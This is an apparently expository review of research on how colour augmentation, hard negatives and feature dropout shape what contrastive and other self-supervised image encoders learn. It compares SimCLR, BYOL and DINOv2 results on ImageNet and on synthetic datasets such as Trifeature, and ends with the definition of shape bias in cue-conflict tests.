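ImageNet photographs come in different sizes, so they need some cropping and resizing, which makes it hard to study other augmentations alone. Chen and colleagues therefore took a random crop of each image, used it unchanged as one view, and applied one or two further augmentations to make the other view. These included a second crop, rotation, blurring, Sobel filtering, colour distortion and cutout, which blanks out part of the image. Altering only one view lowers accuracy, but they argue that it should not much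 change how the augmentations compare.

No single augmentation produced a good representation, even though the networks could identify the partner view almost perfectly. Pairs of augmentations made matching harder but produced much better representations, and cropping with colour distortion stood out among the pairs. This would be expected if each blocks a shortcut that the other leaves open. A network could match cropped views by their colour histograms, which cropping preserves, or match colour-distorted views by the position of a few outlines, since colour distortion leaves edges in place.

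In other runs from the same study, better matching also did not mean a better representation. With normalised outputs and a temperature of 0.1, the network identified the partner 87.8 per cent of the time and the linear probe's accuracy was 64.4 per cent. Without normalisation and at a temperature of 100, matching rose to 92.1 per cent but the probe's accuracy fell to 57.0 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then varied the strength of the colour distortion in the full two-sided setup, and trained supervised networks with the same augmentations for comparison. The figures are ImageNet accuracy in per cent, after 100 epochs (passes through the training images) for SimCLR and 90 for the supervised networks:

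| Augmentation | SimCLR, linear probe | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Colour strength 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| Colour strength 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| Colour strength 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Colour strength 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Colour strength 1, with blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| AutoAugment | 61.1 | 77.1 |

AutoAugment is a set of augmentations found by searching for what helps supervised training. It gave the best supervised result here, but for SimCLR it did worse than plain crops with strong colour distortion.

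Stronger colour distortion raised SimCLR's accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered the supervised network's by 1.3. This suggests that distortion does more than add variety to the training images, since variety alone should help both networks or neither. The labels probably explain the difference. A supervised network that identifies fire engines by their red paint makes an error whenever a blue one appears in training, so training on labels already reduces its reliance on paint alone. In contrastive training, both views show the same object with the same paint, and without jitter nothing penalises a network for using the paint to match them.

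The drop in supervised accuracy is the weaker of the two results in this comparison, because it partly reflects short training. In a separate set of runs, a supervised ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs scored 76.5 per cent with crops alone and 75.6 per cent with colour distortion added. After 500 epochs, it scored 76.2 per cent with crops alone and 76.5 per cent with colour distortion. After 1,000 epochs, the scores were 75.8 and 75.2 per cent. Colour distortion seems to make little difference to a supervised ResNet-50 that is trained for long enough.

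SimCLR's gain of 3.6 points probably understates how much the method depends on colour distortion, because even the weakest setting in the table, strength 1/8, distorts colour considerably. In the published code, the strength setting scales the jitter but not the conversion to greyscale, which each view still undergoes with probability 0.2. Exactly one of the two views is therefore grey in 32 per cent of pairs, and hue can't help match those pairs.

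### Why the encoder keeps more colour than the loss rewards

SimCLR's loss is lowest when both views of an image get the same output, so a network that fully minimised this part of the loss would keep no trace of the augmentations, but the trained network falls well short of that. The earlier tests showed that the projection head removes nearly all trace of rotation, and Chen and colleagues got similar results after adding noise or Sobel filtering to the augmentations. Small networks could tell noisy views from clean ones 99.5 per cent of the time from the encoder's output *h* and 59.6 per cent of the time from the head's output *z*. For telling Sobel-filtered views from ordinary ones, the figures were 96.6 per cent from *h* and 56.3 per cent from *z*. Guessing gives 50 per cent in both tests.

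The exception is greyscale conversion, which remained almost as easy to detect from *z* as from *h*. The encoder is thus less invariant than the loss favours, and so is the head in the case of greyscale conversion. The test is too crude to show which colours the encoder records, but a colour cue could well survive pretraining in weakened form, like the colour bit in the two-bit example with *p* = 0.25.

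One measurement suggests how the head discards information. In a version trained with a linear head, a matrix that maps 2,048 numbers to 2,048 others, relatively few of the matrix's eigenvalues were large. Such a matrix passes on a few directions of *h* and shrinks the rest to nearly zero. Variation in colour can therefore remain in *h* along one of the shrunken directions while barely increasing the loss.

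In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) studied more generally why it helps to cut off the last layers of a trained network. They fitted linear probes at successive layers of a ResNet-50 with a three-layer head. For self-supervised methods, probes on the encoder's output were up to 30 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than probes on the head's output. They attribute this to a mismatch between the pretraining task and the later one. Layers near the loss specialise in what the loss rewards, while earlier layers keep information that other tasks can use.

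The same thing happens in supervised training, so contrastive losses are not the only cause. Bordes and colleagues trained a supervised network with a head on 250 ImageNet classes. A probe did best on the head's output for those classes, but on the encoder's output for classes left out of training. They also found that the best layer is closer to the end of the network when the positive pairs suit the later task better.

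One experiment used rendered scenes with controlled object rotation, floor hue, and spotlight position and hue. After SimCLR pretraining, all of these properties were easier to predict from features before the projection head than after it. Rotation was easiest to predict from the encoder's fourth and last block, but the spotlight's hue was easiest to predict from the third, so some of the specialisation happens inside the encoder. A linear probe on the encoder's final output may therefore understate a network's sensitivity to hue, and an earlier layer might work better for tasks that depend on colour.

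### BYOL and the role of negatives

In contrastive training, a network has little left to gain once it can tell the partner view from the negatives, and the shortcut account relies on this. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, a method without negatives. It trains an online network to predict a target network's output for another view of the same image. The target is a slowly moving average of the online network. Both networks could in principle settle on a constant output, but in practice they do not, provided that the online network has an extra predictor layer on top and the target changes slowly enough.

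Grill and colleagues removed augmentations from BYOL and from their own reproduction of SimCLR, training each for 300 epochs. The accuracies of the linear probes on ImageNet, in per cent, were:

| Augmentations in pretraining | BYOL | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 72.5 | 67.9 |
| Full set without colour distortion | 63.4 | 45.7 |
| Random crops only | 59.4 | 40.3 |

SimCLR lost 22.2 points without colour distortion, while BYOL lost only 9.1. With cropping as the only augmentation, SimCLR lost just another 5.4 points, so most of what it gains from augmentations other than cropping comes from colour distortion.

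Grill and colleagues attribute the difference to the two losses. If two crops share a colour histogram, SimCLR can solve its task with the histogram alone, and its loss doesn't require it to represent anything else. BYOL's loss requires the online network to predict everything in the target's output, including any information about edges or parts. In another of their experiments, a probe on a randomly initialised network reached 1.4 per cent accuracy, but a probe on a second network trained to predict the first one's outputs reached 18.8 per cent. The random outputs evidently contained more information about the image than a probe could use, and training the second network to predict them made some of that information usable.

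This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the negatives from that of other differences between the methods. SimCLR and BYOL also differ in the predictor and the target network, and Grill and colleagues did not add these parts one at a time in the runs without colour distortion. The methods also score differently when their augmentations are nearly the same. On Birdsnap, a bird dataset on which SimCLR did poorly, a probe on BYOL reached 57.2 per cent and one on the reproduced SimCLR reached 42.4 per cent, so strong colour distortion does not always lead to a score as low as SimCLR's.

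Another result fits the idea that jitter matters less when another part of the objective requires information beyond colour. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) reports that removing colour jitter lowered BYOL's score by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. When the network also had to predict how far an image had been rotated, the drop was only 0.61 points. Turning a photograph on its side leaves its colour histogram unchanged, so the network cannot use the histogram to predict the rotation.

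### Pretraining without colour augmentation

Masked image modelling does not involve matching views. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides patches of an image and learns to reconstruct their pixels from the rest. It cannot use colour as a shortcut the way SimCLR can, because knowing that a photograph is mostly red does not tell the network what shapes the hidden patches contain. It still needs colour to get the pixels right, so its loss rewards keeping colour information, unlike SimCLR's, which rewards discarding it.

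Apart from masking, MAE augments images only by random cropping and resizing. In a comparison by Moutakanni and colleagues, a linear probe on a large MAE reached 78.0 per cent on ImageNet. I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden regions instead of their pixels and also uses no colour augmentation, reached 79.3 per cent. BEiT, another masked model, uses colour jitter and reached 73.5 per cent, though with a smaller network. Pretraining can therefore reach good accuracy without colour jitter. But none of these methods match pairs of views, so the results do not show whether methods that do so need jitter.

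Moutakanni and colleagues put that question to DINOv2, one of the strongest methods of the matching kind. Like BYOL, DINOv2 trains a student network to agree with a teacher that is a moving average of the student, and it uses no negatives of SimCLR's kind. A second loss, called iBOT, hides some patches from the student, which has to reproduce the teacher's features for them. The researchers compared four sets of augmentations:

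- Original: DINOv2's full recipe, with colour jitter, random greyscale, blur, flips and solarisation (inverting bright pixels), drawn separately for each crop.
- Shared: the same augmentations, but with identical settings for all crops of an image.
- Crop and resize: random crops at varying zoom, and nothing else.
- Crop: random crops without varying zoom.

The Shared condition separates two effects of colour jitter. It still produces new versions of each photograph, but it no longer pushes the network to ignore colour, because a fire engine that turns magenta in one view turns magenta in the others too. In the two-bit example, sharing the flips between views restores $L_c$ to 1 whatever the value of *p*. If the correlation account is right, a classifier should therefore go back to preferring colour.

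Shared was only slightly less accurate than Original. The gap was 1.3 points when the network was pretrained on ImageNet's standard set of about a million images, 1.0 on the larger ImageNet-22k and 0.4 on a collection of 142 million images. Crop and resize trailed Original by much more on the smallest dataset, but that gap also almost closed on the larger ones. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by increasing the number of training images, and that the invariance they teach is secondary.

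The runs on 142 million images also show how much the masked-patch loss contributes. The figures are again ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe, in per cent:

| Augmentations | With masking and iBOT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| Crop and resize | 83.5 | 82.6 |
| Crop | 83.4 | 82.1 |

With so many images, extra versions of each should matter least, and without iBOT the Shared augmentations were indeed no better than crops alone. Drawing them separately for each view added 1.4 points, probably because this teaches the model invariance. With iBOT, that gain was only 0.4 points. As with the rotation task on CIFAR-10, an additional objective that the model cannot satisfy using colour seems to provide part of the benefit of jitter.

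These results do not overturn SimCLR's. Moutakanni and colleagues compare the 1.2-point drop for Shared with the drops of 27.6 points for SimCLR and 13.1 for BYOL in the earlier ablation, but those SimCLR and BYOL runs used no colour distortion. The closer match is DINOv2 with crop and resize on standard ImageNet, which reached 78.7 per cent, compared with well over 80 for Original. That drop is still far smaller than SimCLR's, but DINOv2 also differs from SimCLR in architecture, training losses and size, and the comparison includes no SimCLR run on 142 million images.

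Training settings may also explain some of the 22.2 points that SimCLR lost without colour distortion, because Grill and colleagues used the same settings throughout their ablations. With settings tuned for large datasets, DINOv2 with crop and resize reached 49.6 per cent on standard ImageNet, 29.1 points below the full recipe. Changing the learning rate alone raised this to 74.2 per cent, and changing the remaining settings to those tuned for the smaller dataset raised it to 78.7.

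Augmentation still matters at scale in some respects. The advantage of the full recipe over the best run without photometric augmentation (changes to pixel values, such as jitter and blur) grew with network size, from 0.6 points for the two smallest networks to 1.5 for the largest. Augmentation also helped more in short training runs. Dropping augmentations other than cropping did not always improve results on tasks with fine distinctions. On iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of species, the runs with iBOT scored 71.4 per cent with crops alone and 73.6 with the full recipe.

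The networks did become less invariant, which matters more for feature preference. Moutakanni and colleagues made 16 augmented views of each of 100 images and measured the average cosine similarity of their representations. It was 0.69 for Original, 0.64 for Shared, 0.58 for crop and resize and 0.56 for crop. The measure does not separate colour from other changes, but it shows that encoders with nearly equal accuracy can respond quite differently to altered images. A crop-only DINOv2 might recognise fire engines partly by their red paint without losing accuracy on ImageNet, where most fire engines are red.

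### Current encoders and the colour they keep

Developers of recent encoders have not generally acted on the finding that colour augmentation is optional. Meta released DINOv3 in August 2025 as a 6.7-billion-parameter network trained on roughly 1.7 billion selected images, along with smaller networks distilled from it. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe the first phase of training as the DINOv2 algorithm at larger scale, with two large and eight small crops per image, and refer to the released configuration files for the remaining settings. DINOv3 therefore probably inherits DINOv2's colour jitter in some form. Four of the five researchers behind the augmentation study, including Moutakanni, also worked on DINOv3, so the team knew that good results were possible without colour jitter.

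The DINOv3 experiments also show why the effect of jitter cannot be inferred by comparing finished encoders on benchmarks. Replacing a raw pool of web images with the selected mixture raised linear-probe accuracy on the species dataset iNaturalist 2021 from 70.1 to 87.0 per cent. Such a large effect from the choice of images could easily hide any effect of colour augmentation on species recognition.

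Some recent recipes use much weaker colour changes. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a DINO-based encoder whose training shifts brightness by at most 0.1, scales saturation and contrast by between 0.8 and 1.2, and shifts hue by at most 0.03. If hue is measured in full turns, as in SimCLR's code, the maximum hue shift is about 11°, too little to turn red into magenta. These ranges correspond to strengths between 1/8 and 1/4 on SimCLR's scale, and the recipe lists no greyscale conversion among its photometric changes. On the correlation account, this training should favour keeping colour information more than SimCLR's does.

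Colour augmentation has spread to supervised training. *DeiT III* (2022), a recipe for training vision transformers with labels, borrows greyscale conversion and solarisation from self-supervised learning to shift the focus towards shape, and also adds colour jitter. A supervised network trained this way cannot serve as a baseline without colour augmentation. If it relies on colour as little as a contrastive network does, this may be because both received similar augmentations, so comparing them would not show that jitter has no effect.

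Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, measured how eleven vision transformers represent colour. They rendered 330 standard colour samples as shaded spheres and tested whether each encoder represents two colours as similar when people tend to give them similar names, according to a model fitted to a survey of 2,496 participants. The rank correlation between encoder similarity and naming similarity was 0.67 for both MAE encoders, 0.55 and 0.58 for the two DINOv2 encoders, and between 0.44 and 0.56 for the other seven, which were trained on captions or class labels. The agreement persisted through the last layer in MAE but declined with depth in DINOv2.

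MAE's lead is to be expected, since its loss rewards accurate colours. The survey gives less support to the idea that jitter lowers the score, because DINOv2, which is trained to make jittered views agree, did no worse than encoders trained to match images to captions. Perhaps any objective built around categories or descriptions weakens fine colour structure in the layers near the output. Igali and Shamoi claim only an association, because the encoders also differ in training data, model size and patch size.

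DINOv2 retains a good deal of colour information even though its pretraining recipe includes both colour jitter and random greyscale. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tests whether a linear probe can read an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, from four sizes of DINOv2. At the best layer of the largest network, the probe was right 80.6 per cent of the time on colour images and 51.8 per cent on greyscale ones. The greyscale score must come from shape, texture and other cues that go with the typical colour, while the further 28.8 points depend on colour visible in the image. The difference was 24.9 points for the smallest network, and visible colour remained readable at some layer of all four encoders.

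## Experiments on artificial images with competing cues

In photographs of fire engines, red paint, ladders and large wheels occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a network has learned. With artificial images, researchers can set the colour, texture and shape of each object independently. Most of these experiments fit a separate linear probe for each cue, which measures whether that cue can be decoded from the network's features. Only a few measure which cue a classifier uses.

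### The default preference for colour

Convolutional networks favour colour even before pretraining. Hermann and Lampinen measured this with Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 images. Each image shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. Every combination has 100 versions, with the shape at a random position and rotated by up to 45° either way. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 with labels, using seven values of each cue, and tested each classifier on images in which another cue took values not seen in training.

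In untrained networks, colour was the easiest cue to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Colour was probably easiest because averaging over the pixels reveals it wherever the object is, whereas recognising a triangle requires relating edges in several places. Training a network to classify one cue made that cue easier to decode and the other two harder, though both could still be decoded with above-chance accuracy.

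Hermann and Lampinen then gave every shape its own colour, so that both cues predicted the label perfectly. They trained networks on 4,900 such images, then fitted decoders for each cue on images in which the cues varied independently. Colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. Although shape had predicted every label, it was even less decodable than before training in two of the three AlexNet layers they examined and in the output of ResNet-50. The same pattern appeared when shape and texture were the two predictive cues, with shape more decodable than texture.

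Training can also suppress a cue that predicts the label only some of the time. In further runs, one cue determined the label and a second matched it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Training suppressed the second cue by roughly the same amount over most of that range, but slightly enhanced it at 0.9. By analogy, a network trained to recognise fire engines by their shape might lose colour information even if half of the engines were red.

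Only one of these experiments measured which cue the network used. Its inputs were strings of 32 binary digits containing an easy cue, which a single linear layer can compute, and a hard one, the parity of two digits, which requires more layers. The hard cue matched the label 90 per cent of the time. Hermann and Lampinen varied the reliability of the easy cue and tested each trained network on data in which one of the cues no longer predicted the label. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80 per cent of the time. This is the trade-off between availability and predictivity that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues later studied, but the result comes from a small network trained on binary strings rather than images.

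Contrastive pretraining also favours colour on Trifeature. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, pretrained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR and with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that stores negatives from earlier batches. They also used a dataset that combines each CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection, placed in a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. The accuracies of the linear probes, in per cent, were as follows (guessing gives 10):

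| Dataset and cue | SimCLR | MoCo-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, colour | 100 | 100 |
| Trifeature, texture | 92 | 99 |
| Trifeature, shape | 44 | 85 |
| Photograph and digit, digit | 99 | 98 |
| Photograph and digit, object | 10 | 77 |

SimCLR learned the digits but nothing useful about the objects in the photographs. MoCo-v2 did much better on both datasets, so the severity of suppression depends on the training method as well as the images.

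### Digits and random bits that crowd out objects

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the competing cue. They first overlaid handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs, repeating one digit image at nine fixed positions in each photograph before applying SimCLR's usual crops and colour distortion. The number of different digit images in the training set controlled how well a digit could identify its photograph. A single digit image shared by every photograph does not help match views, while a thousand different digit images can supply about ten bits of information.

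As the number of digit images rose, probes on the SimCLR encoder got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising ImageNet objects. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. The digits barely reduced the accuracy of a network trained with ImageNet labels, so they were not simply hiding the objects.

A second experiment placed two digits on a blank canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. Augmentation consisted of cropping and resizing. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the small digit, in per cent:

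| Width of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

SimCLR classified the larger digit with at least 97 per cent accuracy throughout. At the higher temperature, its accuracy on the smaller digit fell sharply between widths of 40 and 60. The lower temperature delayed this drop but did not prevent it. Both digits are the same kind of cue, so a difference in size alone can cause the smaller one to be suppressed.

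In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues added random bits to each image as extra channels. Every pixel in an added channel had the same value, and augmentation did not change these channels, so both views of an image carried identical bits. Probe accuracy fell quickly as they added more bits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 were enough to make the encoder stop using the photograph entirely. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a memory of past negatives did not prevent this, and the effect also appeared on ImageNet.

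Counting candidates shows why so few bits suffice. In a batch of 1,024 images, a view's partner is one of 2,047 candidates. Suppose that a network reads only the added bits and guesses evenly among the candidates whose bits match. Its average loss would be:

| Added bits | Other images with the same bits, on average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 7.62 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.86 |
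| 15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

SimCLR can't quite reach these values, because cosine similarity limits how sharply it can separate candidates, but the pattern should be similar. With five bits, information about wheels and edges would still help to find the partner, but with 15 it would hardly help at all. Larger batches help little, since each extra bit doubles the number of images needed to keep matching equally hard. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

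This count cannot be the whole explanation, because BYOL, which has no negatives, also did worse in their preliminary tests. The spectral account suggests another reason. The added bits and all their products are the same in both views, so seven independent bits give 128 different functions (including the constant) that never change between views, enough to fill all 128 outputs of SimCLR's usual projection head. A cue that cropping disturbs even slightly would rank below all of them. This account covers only contrastive losses, so extending it to BYOL is a guess.

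The extra bits reduced accuracy much less for a variational autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct its input. This is consistent with masked autoencoders working well without colour jitter.

Chen and colleagues compare these cues with colour, which crops of one photograph also share and a network can easily detect. This is only an analogy, since none of the three experiments varies colour distortion. Unlike the random bits, the colour histograms of two crops are similar rather than identical, and colour gives some evidence about the object, as red paint does for a fire engine. SimCLR without colour distortion still reached 45.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet in the ablation by Grill and colleagues, so colour seems to weaken object features without eliminating them.

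### Why the loss permits suppression

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines suppression strictly, by comparing how an encoder's outputs are distributed for images with different values of a cue, such as red images and blue images. The encoder suppresses colour if the distribution is the same for every colour. It distinguishes colour if the distributions for different colours do not overlap. A practical encoder will usually fall between the two.

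They prove that the contrastive loss can be equally low at both of these extremes. Suppose that each image has several independent cues, each spread uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output, and that every view still identifies the image it came from. An encoder could output the first cue and ignore the others. Two views of the same image would then receive the same output, and the outputs would cover the sphere evenly. With many negatives, the loss depends only on these two properties, so an encoder that outputs only the second cue would reach the same loss. If colour is one of the cues, an encoder can therefore reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses colour or distinguishes it.

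Colour jitter can break this tie if it makes views of different images identical, because the proof assumes that they never are. Otherwise, which cue is learned depends on the network and the optimiser, and networks tend to learn easy cues first.

Robinson and colleagues pretrained 33 SimCLR encoders on Trifeature with different settings, leaving out colour jitter and greyscale conversion because these would have corrupted the colour cue. Encoders with lower pretraining loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture, so choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would tend to favour colour over the other two cues.

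Texture was always easier to decode than shape, whereas shape was easier to decode in Hermann and Lampinen's networks. Cropping probably explains much of the difference, since Hermann and Lampinen did not crop their images. A 10-by-10-pixel patch is enough to identify any Trifeature texture, so a tight crop preserves the texture but may not preserve the outline. The networks and training objectives also differed, so cropping may not be the only cause.

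### Harder negatives and implicit feature modification

An easy cue is less useful for telling an image apart from negatives that resemble it. Robinson and colleagues gave similar negatives more influence either by lowering the temperature, which increases the weight of the most similar ones, or by sampling them more often. On Trifeature, both methods improved the decoding of shape and texture but worsened the decoding of colour.

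If the blue car in the earlier batch were red like the fire engine, a network that outputs only colour would give all four views the same vector, and its loss would rise from 0.24 to 1.10. The loss of a network that outputs the outline would stay at 0.24. Hard negatives like this red car discourage the use of colour by making different vehicles share a colour, whereas colour jitter does so by making the two views of one vehicle differ in colour.

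The encoder loses colour information because a cue shared by all the images being compared cannot help to tell them apart. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions about uniform cues, every encoder that minimises the contrastive loss suppresses such a shared cue. Hard negatives therefore lead the encoder to replace one cue with another, as strong jitter may also do.

Implicit feature modification is their attempt to avoid the exchange. It changes the network's outputs and leaves the images alone. Let *v* be the output for one view, *v*⁺ the output for its partner and *v*ᵢ⁻ the outputs for the negatives, all of length 1. The method moves the partner's output away from *v* and the negatives' outputs towards it:

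$$v^+ \leftarrow v^+ - \varepsilon v, \qquad v_i^- \leftarrow v_i^- + \varepsilon v$$

No other changes of size ε would increase the loss more. Each one shifts a similarity by exactly ε. Let *s*⁺ be the original similarity between *v* and its partner's output, and *s*ᵢ the original similarity between *v* and the output for negative *i*. The loss then becomes

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \log\Big(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau} \sum_i e^{(s_i - s^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

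Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The ordinary loss lets the network keep using its current cues, while the modified loss can fall further if the network also uses others. With τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, each negative counts about 1.5 times as much relative to the partner as it does in the ordinary loss. For the colour-only network in the original batch, this raises the loss from 0.24 to 0.34.

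The formula contains only similarities, so it can't show which cue produced them. Robinson and colleagues looked up the ImageNet photographs whose outputs were nearest to the modified ones. As they moved the output for a car's partner further away, the nearest photograph showed first another car of similar colour and pose, then one with a different colour and pose, and finally a different type of vehicle. The changes therefore seem to affect recognisable properties of the image, at least in the examples they show.

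On Trifeature, implicit feature modification improved the decoding of colour, texture and shape together at all three temperatures tested. Gains on photographs were smaller. The best setting raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 80.4 to 81.1 per cent on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and from 69.0 to 70.3 per cent on CIFAR-100. On lung scans, a linear model predicted 62 per cent of the variation in a breathing measure, up from 57 per cent, but not every outcome improved significantly.

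The gains on photographs are small compared with the 22 points that SimCLR lost without colour distortion in the ablation by Grill and colleagues. However, Robinson and colleagues kept the standard augmentations when training on photographs, so colour distortion may already have prevented the worst suppression. The results do not show whether their method could replace colour distortion.

Zhang and colleagues pursue the same aim by training several encoders in turn. They group the first encoder's outputs into clusters, then train a second encoder using only negatives from the same cluster as each image. If the first encoder grouped vehicles by colour, the second has to tell red vehicles apart. Joining the outputs of all the encoders preserves the cues learned earlier, but it makes the representation longer and requires repeated training. Applied to CLIP, a network trained to match images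 with captions, the method raised average accuracy from 20.0 to 32.6 per cent on a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP tends to confuse.

### Feature dropout as a rival to invariance

*Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) proposes that augmentations help mainly by making an easy cue fail occasionally, which forces the network to learn other cues as well. Under this account, the network can retain the easy cue, and an augmentation can be useful even if it sometimes destroys information that a later task needs. The usual explanation of colour jitter, by contrast, is that it teaches the network to ignore colour.

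Engineers who wanted complete invariance to hue could convert every image to greyscale, but they rarely do, because many tasks need colour. Complete invariance to brightness would be worse, because repeated brightness shifts turn any photograph entirely black or white, so the network would have to represent all photographs alike. These arguments count against complete invariance, but they have less force against the spectral account, in which a cue shrinks gradually as it becomes less stable between views.

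Tamkin and colleagues overlaid shapes, digits or letters on CIFAR-10 photographs and pretrained SimCLR encoders on the combined images. They altered the images with a viewmaker, a second network that learns to make matching as hard as possible for the encoder. A limit on the total change to the pixels stops it from erasing the image. The viewmaker learned to damage the overlays, for example by drawing extra strokes over letters. The researchers also altered a single image 1,200 times and ran a separate classifier on the altered versions. The classifier's confidence in the correct overlay fell into two groups, one high and one low, so the viewmaker evidently destroyed the overlay in some views and left it intact in others.

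In a further test, they prevented the viewmaker from changing the pixels of the overlay. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent:

| Overlay | Probe identifies | SimCLR's augmentations | Viewmaker | Viewmaker kept off the overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | object in photograph | 76.0 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| Shape | overlay | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Digit | object in photograph | 58.8 | 69.3 | 50.7 |
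| Digit | overlay | 86.7 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| Letter | object in photograph | 74.8 | 71.9 | 23.2 |
| Letter | overlay | 94.1 | 96.9 | 71.8 |

The last column is the strongest evidence for feature dropout. Protecting the overlays from damage lowered object accuracy by 19 to 54 points. Accuracy on the overlays did not improve much either, and letter accuracy fell by 25 points. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the colour of the letters, which was now also protected, suppressed the letters' identity.

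The viewmaker's advantage appeared mainly when an added cue competed with the original one. On CIFAR-10 without overlays it reached 84.5 per cent, against 86.2 for SimCLR's augmentations, and with letters overlaid it was slightly worse at recognising objects. On recordings of spoken digits over background noise, the viewmaker scored 60.8 per cent on the digit and 97.0 on the background, while the better of two standard sets of audio augmentations scored 53.6 and 47.2.

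Tamkin and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a linear network. Each cue has its own correlation between the two views, and adding noise to one cue lowers that cue's correlation. If the weights are small, the noisy cue is already partly learned, and the other cues are not yet learned well, the next small step of gradient descent improves every other cue by more than it would have without the noise.

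Jittering colour can speed up the learning of shape because the loss uses a softmax. The gradient for each cue scales roughly with 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct partner. In the two-vehicle batch, a colour-only network has 1 − *p* = 0.21. Turning one view of each vehicle magenta raises the average of 1 − *p* to about 0.65, so a network that has begun to detect ladders would receive a larger gradient to improve that detection. This effect is absent from the two-bit example because, under the spectral loss, the network learns each cue at its own rate, and jittering colour doesn't affect how it learns shape.

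In simulations, Tamkin and colleagues trained a network on one weak cue and 50 strong ones, and added noise to the strong cues after 50 of 150 steps. The network learned the weak cue faster and lost little of what it had learned about the strong ones. The effect was smaller with fewer strong cues. This matters for colour jitter because jitter disturbs only some of the cues in a photograph.

### Observations that would separate the two accounts

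Contrastive pretraining does not seem to make an encoder completely invariant to the features that augmentation alters. The viewmaker often destroyed the digits, yet a probe could still read them from the encoder with 94.3 per cent accuracy, and DINOv2 retains a good deal of colour information despite colour jitter in pretraining. Partial invariance can explain much of this evidence, however. A digit that survives in some pairs of views is still positively correlated between views, so the encoder should represent it more weakly but not lose it entirely. If the encoder has few outputs, damage to the digit also frees some of them to represent the object.

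The blue fire engine example can't distinguish the spectral account from feature dropout. Under the spectral account, a classifier switches from colour to shape because jitter shrinks the colour feature, whereas under feature dropout it could switch because the shape feature grows. A linear classifier with small weights depends on the relative size of the two features, so it could give the same answer in both cases.

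Measuring each cue separately would be more informative. Researchers could pretrain encoders on Trifeature with several strengths of colour jitter and record how strongly the representation varies with colour and with shape. If stronger jitter increased the variation with shape but barely changed the variation with colour, that would support feature dropout, whereas a decrease for colour with no change for shape would support invariance. The encoder would need plenty of outputs, because otherwise the changes might only reflect limited space for both cues. Tamkin and colleagues did not vary colour jitter on its own, so their results do not show which of these happens.

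Another test would remove the colour shortcut before applying jitter. If every training image had the same colour histogram, and colours appeared in different places in different crops, colour would help little in matching views. The feature dropout account predicts that jitter would then barely improve how well the encoder learned shape. The invariance account predicts that jitter would still reduce whatever colour information the encoder had kept, making a later classifier less likely to use colour.

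The DINOv2 runs with shared augmentations do not distinguish between the two accounts. Sharing the jitter between the two views removes the pressure to ignore colour and leaves colour perfectly reliable for matching them, so under both accounts jitter should then help only by adding variety.

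## Tests on images whose cues disagree

Most of the experiments on artificial images measured which cues a probe could read from an encoder. Cue-conflict tests instead measure which category a classifier assigns when two cues point to different ones. A typical test image shows a knife with the skin of an elephant. Researchers make such images by style transfer, which keeps the outlines of one photograph and replaces its surface patterns with those of another. The label "knife" indicates that the classifier used shape, as people usually do, and "elephant" indicates that it used texture.

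### How shape bias is computed

Robert Geirhos's group published the standard set of images in 2019. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe it as 1,280 images in 16 categories, made by combining 160 pictures used for shape with 48 used for texture. Hermann and colleagues leave out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category. An ImageNet classifier gives a probability to each of 1,000 classes, so they add up the probabilities within each of the 16 categories to get its answer. Shape bias is then

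$$B = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the images classified correctly by shape and by texture.

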